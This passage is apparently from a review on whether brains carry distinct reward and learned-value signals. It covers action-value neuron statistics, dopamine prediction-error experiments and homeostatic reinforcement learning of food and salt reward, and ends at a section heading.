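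An experimenter who stimulates a group of neurons doesn't know beforehand whether they carry a reward, an estimate or an error. Stimulating neurons that carry an error would train later choices, as a reward would. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025), Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues let mice turn a wheel left or right to earn stimulation of their dopamine neurons, and a particular sound announced the stimulation. One model of the mice's choices treated the sound as the reward, and another treated the stimulation as a prediction error. The two models fitted the choices about equally well.

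The test with changing alternatives works only if the experimenter measures the right signal, because values and prediction errors should shift with expectations on either account. The prediction error at the juice, for example, shrinks as the juice becomes expected, even though the juice stays the same. Only a signal that never shifts would count as the reward of the learned-estimate account.

Hayden and Niv suggest a stricter test of whether neurons carry value, by which they mean the worth of a single item on a common scale. This is closer to reward than to V(s) in reinforcement learning. Such neurons should respond to two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice much as they respond to one picture that promises 0.2 ml, even when the monkey has never seen the two pictures together. Their response to a picture should also stay the same if the monkey comes to prefer it only because the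 experimenter has shown it often. If neurons passed both parts of the test, attention or a planned movement would be unlikely to explain their responses. In 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tried the first part, with the two pictures.

### Learning without values

A learner can choose well without storing the value of any action. Hayden and Niv imagine an actor, in an actor-critic system, with four possible actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. It may end up always choosing the third action, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. This is a perfect policy, but the weights don't show that the fourth action is just as good as the third or that the second is better than the first. The critic in such a system still estimates the value of each state, but some other policy learners don't.

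Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated one of these. Their learner chooses between two actions, such as left and right, and stores a single number, W, which sets the probability of going left:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−W))

A reward makes the learner more likely to repeat its last choice, and a failure makes it less likely to. W starts at 0, so the probability of going left starts at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.17, one reward for going left raises W to 0.085 and the probability to about 0.52. The learner never estimates how good left or right is, but it learned to favour the better side in each of four blocks with different reward probabilities. It took 228 trials on average to complete all four.

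Policy learners can be hard to rule out in real animals too. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues fitted value-learning and policy-learning models to their mice's choices, and the models fitted about equally well. When the researchers simulated choices from each model, they couldn't reliably tell which model had produced them. They had not designed the task to separate the two kinds of model.

Even if a policy learner explained all the observations, that would not establish the strong context-only account. It would be evidence against stored values but not against a reward signal, because reward still trains the policy.

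### Can slow drift look like value?

Many neuroscientists thought that recordings had settled whether the brain stores values. Researchers fit a learning model to an animal's choices, use it to calculate how much the animal values each action on every trial, and look for neurons whose firing follows the value of exactly one action. Studies using this method have reported that roughly 10 to 40% of neurons in the striatum are such *action-value neurons*.

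Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein tested the method on 20,000 simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and were unrelated to any task. It classed 42% of them as action-value neurons, when slightly under 10% would be expected by chance. It also identified 42% of simulated neurons that did carry action values.

The standard statistical test treats every trial as independent evidence, but a learned value and a drifting firing rate both change only a little from one trial to the next. Over a couple of hundred trials, each may make only a few large swings, and these will often line up by chance. Longer sessions don't help; doubling the number of blocks did not lower the error rate.

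Real neurons can also appear to represent action values when they do not. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein compared recordings from the motor cortex of a monkey and the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats with values from unrelated simulated sessions. They identified "action-value neurons" in 36% of the monkey recordings and 23% of the rat recordings.

They proposed a stricter test, which counts a neuron as a value neuron only if its activity follows the values from its own session more closely than the values from sessions on other days. In earlier recordings from the basal ganglia of rats that were learning to choose, the standard analysis had classed 32% of neurons as action-value neurons. The stricter test left 3.6%, not far above the roughly 2% expected by chance at their threshold. But it is also less sensitive, and detected only 29% of the simulated neurons that did carry values.

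Errors can also have causes other than drift. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons that followed the policy learner's probability of going left, the standard method classed 38% of them as action-value neurons, although the learner had no action values. The probability of going left depends on the difference between the two values that the researcher calculates, so it is related to both. Because firing is noisy, often only one of these relationships is strong enough to detect, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the neuron is unrelated to the other action.

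One proposed solution is to mix trials with different, clearly marked reward probabilities in random order, then compare firing late in the session with the sum and the difference of those probabilities. A policy neuron should follow only the difference, and an action-value neuron should follow both. In simulations, 32% of action-value neurons met this test for action value, compared with 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of neurons whose firing drifted.

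In the main reply, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalysed their own recordings from eight brain areas in rats. They used four tests that allow for slow drift, after checking on artificial neurons that each test gave only about 5% false positives. Three of the tests showed more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum, which other researchers have linked to habits. The fourth, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's comparison with other days, showed fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including the striatum.

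Shin and colleagues think this comparison may be too strict for experiments like theirs. The better side switched at the start of every block, and blocks lasted about 40 trials, so values from different days tended to rise and fall together or in opposite directions. The activity of a neuron that does encode value could therefore correlate with another day's values almost as well as with those from the day it was recorded.

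The results were less clear on the problem of policy neurons. Depending on the area, 26 to 63% of the neurons that followed an action's value also followed the sum of the two values, and 13 to 43% followed the difference. At most 23% followed only an action's value. Neurons in monkeys showed similar mixtures in a task that avoided the problem of drift by varying the values at random from trial to trial. Many areas seem to carry information about value, but with few neurons devoted to it.

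Pan-Vazquez and colleagues, who also allowed for slow drift, recorded 5,109 neurons in the striatum of eight mice and found that 20.2% followed action values. Drift is therefore unlikely to explain all the apparent value neurons. But the values came from a model of the mice's choices that was hardly better than models without action values, so the recordings alone cannot show that the mice used such values to choose.

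## Do dopamine neurons signal errors in predicted reward?

The best physiological evidence for the learned-estimate account comes from dopamine neurons. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the firing of these neurons in macaques with the reward prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), and found a close match. In the experiments they drew on, 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons showed this match, according to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*. These neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted reward, did not respond to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward did not arrive. These responses last only one or two tenths of a second.

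The match matters because the error formula contains both a reward, r, and a learned value, V. If dopamine neurons compute δ, something in the brain must serve as r and something must serve as V. But dopamine carries only their combination, and other signals could also rise at cues and surprises.

### Value, or change in value?

As a freely moving animal approaches a reward, dopamine in its striatum often rises steadily for several seconds. Value should rise in the same way, so some researchers concluded that these ramps represent value itself. In *What does dopamine mean?* (2018), Josh Berke argues that dopamine conveys motivational value as well as prediction errors, and that receptors on dopamine terminals influence its release locally, independently of cell body firing.

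An error signal can also ramp. Before the reward arrives, r is 0, and if γ is close to 1, the error is roughly V(s′) − V(s), the change in value. Suppose that seven evenly spaced points on the way to a reward have values of 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and 21. The error then rises along with value, from 1 to 6. A sudden jump from the second point to the sixth would distinguish the two signals. A value signal would step up from 1 to 15 and then continue to 21, while an error signal would spike to 14 and then drop to 6 on the next step.

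Kim, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, created such jumps in virtual reality. Each mouse stood on a wheel and watched a corridor scroll past at a fixed speed, whether or not it ran, and received a drop of water near the end. On some trials, the scene jumped forwards, froze for five seconds, or moved at twice or half the usual speed. The long and short jumps ended at the same point, so a value signal should have reached the same level after both. The 2019 preprint of the study gives these results for activity in dopamine axons in the ventral striatum:

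| Change to the scene | Prediction if dopamine carries value | Prediction if dopamine carries the error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long jump | Step up, then a further rise | Large spike | Spike 2.25 times as high as the normal peak |
| Short jump to the same point | Step up to the same level | Smaller spike | Spike 1.35 times as high as the normal peak |
| Five-second pause | Steady level | Fall to baseline | Fall to baseline |
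| Double speed | Same peak | Higher peak | Higher peak |
| Half speed | Same peak | Lower peak | Lower peak |

In 9 of the 11 mice that experienced the jumps and the pause, the individual mouse's pattern of responses favoured the prediction-error account. The pause is the weakest of these tests, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because a mouse that thought the trial was over would also lower its estimate of value. Surprise at the jump doesn't explain the spikes either, because they were larger when the water reward was larger and were absent in mice that had not learned to expect water in the corridor.

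The researchers found the same general pattern in the firing of dopamine cell bodies and in dopamine release. Of 18 identified dopamine neurons, 14 fired more at a jump than on a normal trial. So ramps in this task did not depend on local control at the terminals, although Kim and colleagues allow that firing and release may diverge over minutes. The result may not apply to the whole striatum, since others have reported dopamine release that resembles value in the medial part of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the ventral striatum.

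The ramps are still slightly puzzling. If a mouse had learned the corridor perfectly, V(s) would equal γV(s′) at every step before the water, so the error would be zero. A ramp therefore means that value rises more steeply near the goal than discounting alone would produce. Kim and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is responsible. The mouse can always see how close it is to the water, whereas an animal that has to judge elapsed time becomes less sure as it waits, which could flatten its value estimates near the reward. The suggestion is plausible, but it adds an assumption to the error theory about what the animal knows of its position.

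### Does dopamine cause learning?

Researchers have also used a phenomenon called *blocking* to test whether dopamine makes animals learn. Suppose an animal has learned that a tone predicts sugar water. The experimenter then presents the tone together with a lamp, followed by the same sugar water. The animal learns little about the lamp, because the tone already predicts the reward. In many learning models, the values of cues that occur together add up. If the tone has a value of 1, the lamp 0 and the reward 1, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so neither cue's value changes.

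*The causal role between phasic midbrain dopamine signals and learning* describes an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues (2013) supplied the missing error artificially. They used *optogenetics*, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to activate dopamine neurons in rats when the reward followed the pair of cues. The rats then learned to respond to the cue that would normally have been blocked. If the stimulation acted as an error of 0.5 and the learning rate were 0.5, the lamp in the example would gain 0.25 from the first pairing.

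*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes a similar experiment in monkeys. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to prefer a picture followed by juice and dopamine stimulation to one followed by juice alone. Their dopamine neurons also began to respond more strongly to the preferred picture.

The effect of stimulation also depends on its timing. In a task where mice judged a visual stimulus and then received water for a correct choice, dopamine tracked predicted value before the outcome and the prediction error afterwards. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* reports that learning depended on the response after the outcome, not on the response before it.

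It is less clear what the animals learn. In three experiments, rats received dopamine stimulation while learning which events followed which. The rats associated the cues with the particular events that came next, whether or not those events were rewarding, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* concludes that in such situations dopamine helps animals learn associations, rather than transferring value from a reward to whatever came before it.

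This matters because the strong context-only account allows animals to learn beliefs, and an association between two events is close to a belief, so a defender could say that dopamine teaches the animal about the world without changing its preferences. That explanation is less convincing for mice that press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* notes that some of these mice keep pressing even when the stimulation comes with an electric shock to the feet. Believing that the lever produces stimulation doesn't by itself give a mouse a reason to press it. Either the stimulation must also attract the mouse or it must have strengthened the pressing directly, and in both cases dopamine has changed more than beliefs.

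### How a circuit could compute the error

If dopamine neurons receive a value signal and respond to changes in it, researchers should be able to find both the signal and the step that turns it into an error. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for both in mice. Instead of giving the mice water, they presented an odour and, on 75% of trials, stimulated dopamine axons in the lateral nucleus accumbens shortly afterwards. Over days of training, dopamine began to rise at the odour and to dip when the stimulation was omitted. These changes were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water, but the theory predicts both.

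The training also changed a group of striatal neurons that have the D1 type of dopamine receptor. These neurons came to respond more strongly to the odour but did not respond to the dopamine itself. This is how a value signal should behave, since it should respond to a cue that predicts the outcome and not to the outcome.

Campbell and colleagues then reversed the experiment. In untrained mice, they drove the D1 neurons in seven patterns and measured dopamine. Dopamine rose when D1 activity began and dipped when it stopped. During long, steady stimulation, it settled slightly below its baseline. This last detail is informative because a signal that simply measured change would settle at the baseline. If value stays constant and no reward comes, the prediction error is

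δ = γV − V = −(1 − γ)V

which is negative whenever γ is less than 1. With a value of 10 and γ of 0.9, the error is −1.

The circuit behaves as though it adds the most recent D1 activity and subtracts the activity from slightly earlier. The balance between the two sets the discount factor, γ. For dopamine neurons that project to the lateral nucleus accumbens, Campbell and colleagues estimate γ at 0.53 per second, close to the 0.56 that Masset and colleagues had found in a different task. Sousa and colleagues had found about 0.9. A reward three seconds away keeps 15% of its value at 0.53 per second and 73% at 0.9.

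Different neurons may have different discount factors. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine discounts future rewards more steeply in the dorsolateral striatum of rats than in the ventral striatum, with the dorsomedial striatum in between. Campbell and colleagues' estimates for mice tended in the opposite direction, but the differences between regions were not statistically significant. They based their estimates on stimulating neurons rather than on rewards that the animals experienced, so the two sets of estimates may not measure quite the same thing.

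Several discount factors could together explain why people and animals discount rewards heavily over the first short delay and less over later ones, which a single γ cannot reproduce. For example, if half the neurons have a γ of 0.5 per second and half have 0.9, the average of their discounted values falls by 30% in the first second and by only about 10% in the eleventh.

Neurons may also differ in how they treat good and bad surprises. Suppose a cue brings one drop of juice half the time and nothing otherwise. An estimate that moves three times as far after good surprises as after bad ones will settle around 0.75, and one with the opposite bias will settle around 0.25. If the cue always brings half a drop, both will settle at 0.5. The two estimates together can therefore distinguish a gamble from a certainty, which a single average can't do. Some researchers apply this idea, called *distributional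 reinforcement learning*, to dopamine neurons. If they are right, the brain learns many estimates of value instead of a single V, but it still needs rewards to train them.

### Looking backwards from the reward

Jeong and colleagues (2022) dispute that dopamine signals reward prediction errors at all. They argue that dopamine helps an animal find the causes of a reward by looking backwards from it. After a reward, a *retrospective* learner estimates how often the cue came before it, whereas a *prospective* learner estimates how often a reward follows the cue.

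Suppose a tone sounds 40 times and a drop of juice follows it 30 times. The prospective probability is 30/40, or 0.75. If the animal receives no other juice, the retrospective probability is 30/30, or 1. If the experimenter adds 30 drops at other times, the prospective probability is still 0.75, but the retrospective probability falls to 30/60, or 0.5. An animal that knows the retrospective probability can work out the prospective one by multiplying by the number of rewards and dividing by the number of tones (0.5 × 60/40 = 0.75). It can therefore predict rewards without an error signal of the usual kind.

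Animals respond less to a cue when they also receive rewards without it. Both theories can explain this. On the retrospective view, the cue has become a less likely cause of the reward. On the prediction-error view, the animal now expects some reward all the time, so V(s) is already high when the cue arrives, and the cue raises it less.

Qian and colleagues designed a way to separate the explanations. If a second cue announces the extra rewards, the retrospective probability for the first cue falls just as far as before. But the animal has less reason to expect juice when neither cue is present, so the prediction-error theory predicts a smaller effect, which Qian and colleagues found. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals often come to treat two cues for the same reward alike. Every reward would then still follow "some cue", so the retrospective view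 would also predict a smaller effect. This reply depends on whether the mice treated the cues alike.

Another finding is harder to reconcile with the standard learning rule. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that, across many conditions in mice, the amount learned from each experience was proportional to the time between rewards. If rewards come ten times further apart, mice learn about ten times as much from each pairing of cue and reward, so they learn about as much in an hour with 6 pairings as in an hour with 60. Under the formula V(s) ← V(s) + αδ with a fixed learning rate α, they should learn more from 60 pairings. A theorist can let α grow with the interval, but the formula doesn't explain why it should. The interpretation of the dopamine ramps is also in dispute, since *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*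 (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) links them to the timescale of the animal's surroundings.

If the retrospective theory is right, dopamine recordings are no longer good evidence that the brain trains a value function with δ. The case against a reward signal would be weaker. A drop of juice starts the search for a cause and a random flicker of light usually does not, so the brain must still mark some events as worth explaining.

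### Errors that are not about reward

Some dopamine signals appear to concern neither reward nor value. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, used *sensory preconditioning*, in which rats first learn that one neutral cue predicts a second, then that the second predicts food. There is no food in the first stage, so the reward prediction error should be zero. Yet dopamine release in two parts of the striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues. In the second stage, it tracked errors in predicting reward.

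The procedure can also show where value comes from. The first cue is never paired with food, so it has no stored value from direct experience, but a rat could infer its value by combining the two things it has learned. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors in a common framework*, found that dopamine neurons respond to inferred value as well as stored value. The V in the error formula may therefore sometimes come from a model of the world.

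*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of error, the *action prediction error*, which is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it was already disposed to take it. If a mouse turns left at a certain sound when its tendency to do so is 0.6, the error is 0.4, and learning from it strengthens the tendency whether or not the turn was rewarded. Such a signal could build habits through repetition alone. It is compatible with reward prediction errors elsewhere in the brain, but it means that a burst of dopamine is not by itself evidence of value.

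### Is there a separate reward signal upstream?

Even a perfect recording of the prediction error δ would not be enough to work out the reward r and the value V separately. An error of 0.5 could come from a reward of 1 when the animal predicted 0.5, or from a reward of 0.5 when it predicted none. Wiewiora proved more generally that two animals with different rewards and different initial values can produce identical errors at every step.

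Researchers usually get around this by giving the same drop of water with and without warning. If the response is 1 without warning and 0.2 with it, they infer a reward of 1 and a value of 0.8. But this assumes the reward term is the same in both cases. A defender of the strong context-only account could say instead that the brain produces a single evaluation of the water, which is lower when the water is expected.

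One way to answer the defender is to look at the neurons that feed the dopamine cells. Many models had assumed that one group of inputs carries the actual reward, another carries the expected reward, and dopamine neurons subtract the second from the first. Tian, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Distributed and mixed information in monosynaptic inputs to dopamine neurons*, tested this in mice by recording, in seven brain areas, neurons that connect directly to dopamine cells. They found information about reward and expectation spread across these areas and often mixed within single neurons. Many of the neurons already carried part of the prediction error. *Striatal and Tegmental Neurons Code Critical Signals for Temporal-Difference Learning* notes that Tian and colleagues also reported some "pure reward" and "pure expectation" neurons.

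Amo, Uchida and Watabe-Uchida (2024), in *Glutamate inputs send prediction error of reward*, measured the total release of glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, onto dopamine neurons in mice. Glutamate release rose less for expected water than for unexpected water, whereas inputs that carried only reward would respond equally to both. Release also dipped when expected water did not come, and rose less for a water cue when an earlier cue had predicted it. These responses resembled a prediction error. However, unpleasant events increased glutamate release but reduced dopamine activity.

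A measure of total release could hide a small group of inputs that signal only reward. But these inputs could not easily explain the dip, because a neuron that signalled only reward would have nothing to respond to when the water failed to arrive. At least some of the excitatory inputs must already combine information about what happened with what the animal expected.

A later stage could still recover reward (r) and value (V) from neurons that mix them. If one neuron carries r + V and another carries r − V, adding their signals gives 2r and subtracting them gives 2V. The recordings do rule out a circuit in which every input to the dopamine neurons carries only reward or only value. The learned-estimate account could be true without such a circuit, but the anatomy is no longer straightforward evidence for it.

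Intervening in the brain gives better evidence that the two contributions are distinct. Campbell and colleagues trained mice to expect water after an odour, then silenced the lateral nucleus accumbens with a drug. Suppose the water brings a reward of 1 and the odour has a value of 0.8. If silencing removed only the value, the response to the odour should fall from 0.8 to 0, the response to expected water should rise from 0.2 to 1, and the response to unexpected water should stay at 1. As this predicts, the odour response shrank, the response to expected water grew dramatically, and the response to unexpected water did not show a similar increase. Responses to unfamiliar odours did not change, so the drug had not simply weakened responses to smells.

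The drug removed much of the expectation while the brain continued to register the water, which is hard to explain if the brain makes a single, indivisible evaluation. But the experiment isolated only value, because the signal that remained could still depend on thirst, on the other rewards available, or on expectations represented elsewhere in the brain. To identify that signal as the theory's r, researchers would need to trace it to neurons whose response to the water stays the same when expectations and alternatives change, and show that activating those neurons trains the value signal.

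## Why does food stop feeling rewarding when the body has had enough?

How good food seems depends on how much the body needs it. The main formal theory of this effect defines reward as the amount by which an outcome reduces a bodily need, and distinguishes this reward from learned value.

### Pleasure and need

The physiologist Michel Cabanac asked people who had fasted to smell orange syrup repeatedly for an hour, and they continued to find it pleasant. *On the state-dependent nature of odor perception* reports that when the same people drank 100 grams of glucose dissolved in water, their ratings of the smell fell steeply over the hour. Cabanac found related changes for tastes and temperatures. In 1971, he introduced the term *alliesthesia*, from the Greek for "changed sensation", to describe pleasure or displeasure that depends on the state of the body.

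Whether a stimulus feels pleasant depends on the gap between the body's state and its target. *The Response of Human Thermal Sensation and Its Prediction to Temperature Step-Change* gives the example of someone whose core temperature is 37.5°C. The body's target is normally about 37°C, so warmth on the skin feels unpleasant. If a fever raises the target to 38°C, the same warmth feels pleasant, even though the person's core temperature is still 37.5°C.

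People can also tire of one food while still enjoying others. In *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man*, Rolls, Rolls and colleagues (1981) asked 32 people to rate the taste of eight foods, eat one of them for lunch, and rate all eight again 2 and 20 minutes after the meal. The food they had eaten lost more of its pleasantness than the others did, an effect called *sensory-specific satiety*. In a second experiment, with 24 people, this effect influenced how much they went on to eat.

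Edmund Rolls discovered the effect while recording from a neuron in a monkey's hypothalamus. The neuron responded to a sweet taste until the monkey had eaten its fill. When Rolls then took a peanut out of his pocket, the neuron responded strongly to the sight of it. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes this discovery and reports that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex also respond less to a food the monkey has eaten to satiety, but no less to other foods.

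Ratings may not measure pleasure alone, since people who want no more cake may call it less pleasant for that reason. Berridge (1991), in *Modulation of Taste Affect by Hunger, Caloric Satiety, and Sensory-Specific Satiety*, avoided this problem by filming rats while solutions flowed into their mouths. Rats lick their paws and stick out their tongues at tastes they like, and gape and shake their heads at tastes they dislike. After a large meal of cereal, they showed fewer signs of liking sweet tastes. Milk delivered straight to the stomach had at least as strong an effect, so fullness can reduce pleasure even when the rats haven't tasted the meal. The signs of liking fell further when the rats had just filled up on the food that Berridge was testing. General fullness and sensory-specific satiety therefore seem to affect liking separately.

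### Reward as a fall in need

In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull argued that outcomes are rewarding because they reduce bodily needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reward for a learning system. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a *set point*, which is its ideal level. The *drive*, D, measures how far the internal state, h, is from the set point. If an outcome changes the internal state by k, its reward is the fall in drive:

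r = D(h) − D(h + k)

Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and D = (10 − h)². A hungry animal starts at h = 4, and each bite adds 2.

| Bite | Energy before | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Second | 6 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fourth | 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The bites are identical, but each is less rewarding than the one before, and the fourth is punishing because it takes the animal past its set point. A system can still learn values from these rewards, as long as its state includes the animal's hunger.

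The theory also covers competing needs. One version of Keramati and Gutkin's formula raises the gap for each need to the fourth power, adds the results and takes the square root. With a single need, this gives the same numbers as before. But if the animal is also 8 units short of water, the reward for the first bite falls from 20 to about 7.5. Hunger likewise suppresses sexual behaviour, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

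Squaring the gap makes the animal cautious. At an energy level of 4, a guaranteed bite gives a reward of 20, while an even chance of a double bite or nothing gives 16 on average. Losses also matter more than equal gains. At a level of 6, gaining 2 units gives a reward of 12 and losing 2 gives −20. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a review of the framework, counts both effects among its successes. These successes are modest because both effects follow from the shape of the drive function, which the theorist is free to choose.

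A riskier prediction is that reward falls when a portion is too large. For the animal at 4, a portion of 6 gives a reward of 36, a portion of 8 gives 32 and a portion of 12 gives nothing. Older models that multiply portion size by hunger predict that reward keeps rising with portion size.

### Why this reward keeps the body near its set point

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point, provided that it discounts the future. Let Φ = −D, so that Φ is highest at the set point. Each reward is then the change in Φ, and the return from a starting state h₀ is

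G = [Φ(h₁) − Φ(h₀)] + γ[Φ(h₂) − Φ(h₁)] + γ²[Φ(h₃) − Φ(h₂)] + …

Φ(h₁) appears twice, once with a weight of 1 and once with a weight of −γ, which leaves (1 − γ)Φ(h₁). The same happens one step later with Φ(h₂), which leaves γ(1 − γ)Φ(h₂). If the drive has an upper limit, collecting all the terms gives

G = −Φ(h₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(h₁) + γΦ(h₂) + γ²Φ(h₃) + …]

The animal can't change where it started, so if γ is less than 1, it can increase the return only by increasing the discounted sum of later values of Φ. It does this by approaching the set point quickly and staying there.

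With γ = 0.9, the hungry animal earns 20 + 10.8 + 3.24, or about 34, if it starts its three useful bites immediately. If it waits two steps first, it earns about 27.6. With γ = 1, both plans yield 36, because the rewards add up to the total fall in drive whatever route the animal takes. An animal could then nearly starve before eating and still earn the same total, because the extra reward for recovering would cancel the punishment for getting hungrier.

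Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay healthy. This conclusion depends on their definition of reward as a change in drive. If an animal instead lost reward equal to its current drive, D, at every step, it would hurry to eat even without discounting (γ = 1).

These two kinds of animal are closely related. In potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, the added reward is γΦ(h′) − Φ(h). Keramati and Gutkin's reward lacks the γ, so it equals a shaping term plus a remainder:

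Φ(h′) − Φ(h) = [γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)] + (1 − γ)Φ(h′)

The remainder is a small, steady punishment for being away from the set point. An animal that received only this punishment would have the same best policy as one that received the full reward. By Wiewiora's result, it would also make the same choices while learning, if its initial value estimates were lower by D in each bodily state. Experiments that measure only choices therefore may not show whether eating is rewarding or hunger is punishing. Yoshida and colleagues mention earlier work that connected the theory with shaping.

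The theory can explain why animals act before they are in need, which Hull had serious difficulty explaining. In one experiment, rats received a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the signal came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent learns to do this because warming up early keeps its temperature closer to normal over the next 24 hours. Keramati and Gutkin also predict that animals could learn to press a lever for warmth in response to a signal that comes before cold, which a reflex alone would not explain.

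### Taste as a forecast

Food takes time to reach the blood, but dopamine neurons respond to it almost immediately. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that taste and smell supply an estimate, k̂, of how much the food will change the body. In their model, the brain computes the reward from this estimate, while the body changes by the true amount, k.

An experiment from 1969 supports this separation. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead, either into the mouth or directly into the stomach. Animals that got water in the mouth quickly switched to the yellow key, then slowed down as they drank. Those that got it in the stomach never switched. But when the experimenter varied how much water arrived by each route, when the animals stopped pecking depended only on the total amount.

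The estimate itself may be learned. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, give it an innate starting value and then correct it after each drink:

k̂ ← k̂ + ε(k − k̂)

Here ε is a learning rate. With ε at 0.1, if the estimate for a taste is 2 units of salt but the body gains none, it falls to 1.8.

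Reward then draws on a learned estimate, as Byrnes's hedonic signal does. It can still be a ground-truth signal, because the body corrects the estimate, k̂, and the value function doesn't help produce it.

### Dopamine after a large meal

In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner* (2016), Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues measured dopamine release in eight rats that pressed one lever for food pellets and another for sugar water. Before some sessions, the rats had an hour of free access to one of the two. They ate about 11.5 grams of pellets or drank about 25 millilitres of sugar water, and afterwards they usually chose the other reward.

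During the sessions, a lever occasionally delivered the wrong reward. When the rats had filled up on sugar water, an unexpected pellet increased dopamine. When they had filled up on pellets, unexpected sugar water increased dopamine, but an unexpected pellet had no visible effect. All of these rewards were unexpected, so the difference must come from how much the rats now valued each one.

Within the first fifth of a session, the cue for the reward the rats had not filled up on also came to produce more dopamine than the other cue. The difference came partly from experiencing the rewards in the new state, but some of it appeared while the rats first worked the lever, before they had tasted either reward in that session. When the rats returned hungry for a later session, their dopamine responses were back to normal on the first trial, before they could have relearned what the cues were worth.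 The brain may therefore store separate values for different bodily states, as V(s, h) allows.

After the rats had filled up on pellets, the cue for sugar water produced more dopamine than it did in ordinary sessions, when they were hungry. This is hard to explain with a simple version of the homeostatic theory. Sugar and pellets both supply energy, so if energy were the only need, a full stomach should have made both less rewarding. The dry pellets may have made the rats thirsty, in which case a theory with separate needs for energy and water could still explain the result.

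### Dopamine and the need for salt

Salt allows a cleaner test because a change in need can reverse its appeal. Rats normally avoid very salty water, but they drink it eagerly after a drug has made them lose sodium. Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016), in *Physiological state gates acquisition and expression of mesolimbic reward prediction signals*, measured dopamine release in both conditions. The dopamine response to the salt itself changed with the rats' need, whatever their previous experience. The rats developed a dopamine response to a cue for salt only after extensive experience of the salt when they needed it, and that response also depended on their current need. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, likewise found that a lack of sodium changed how dopamine neurons responded to the taste of salt.

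Duriez and colleagues simulated such rats with the homeostatic theory. They chose the model's settings so that salt-depleted agents would drink little potassium solution when sodium was also available, as real rats do, and then examined the agents' prediction errors. Sodium produced positive errors, matching the dopamine responses in rats. This is only a moderately strong test, because a model that rewards the taste of sodium when the body is low on it will almost inevitably produce positive errors.

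Lithium chloride tastes much like sodium chloride to a rat, but it does not replace missing sodium. Salt-depleted rats drink the two equally, and so did the simulated agents. A drug that blocks sodium channels on the tongue also blocks the dopamine response to salt in depleted rats, because it removes the taste of sodium while leaving the need for it unchanged. Both findings suggest that dopamine depends on the body's current need combined with a prediction, based on taste, of whether a substance will meet it.

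*Need selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses* notes that food cues trigger more dopamine release in hungry animals than in full ones, and that thirst likewise strengthens the dopamine response to water cues.

### Is there a reward apart from bodily state?

These experiments rule out a reward that depends only on the food, but the learned-estimate account and the weak context-only account both allow reward to vary with internal state. Cone and colleagues' findings are harder for the strong context-only account to explain, because need changed the response to salt immediately, while the response to the cue depended on what had happened when salt was attractive. We would expect this pattern if a state-dependent reward trains a separate prediction. A defender of the strong account could reply that dopamine is only one of the brain's routes to a preference. Experiments on behaviour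 are needed to test whether animals themselves must have new experience before they treat a cue differently.

The experiment with the yellow key is also evidence for a reward signal. If the animals acted only on beliefs about what would relieve their thirst, they should have pecked the key to get water into their stomachs. But this water relieves thirst slowly, so the animals may never have learned that the key caused the relief. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter would have to show that the animals knew what the key did and still ignored it.

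### Satiety before digestion

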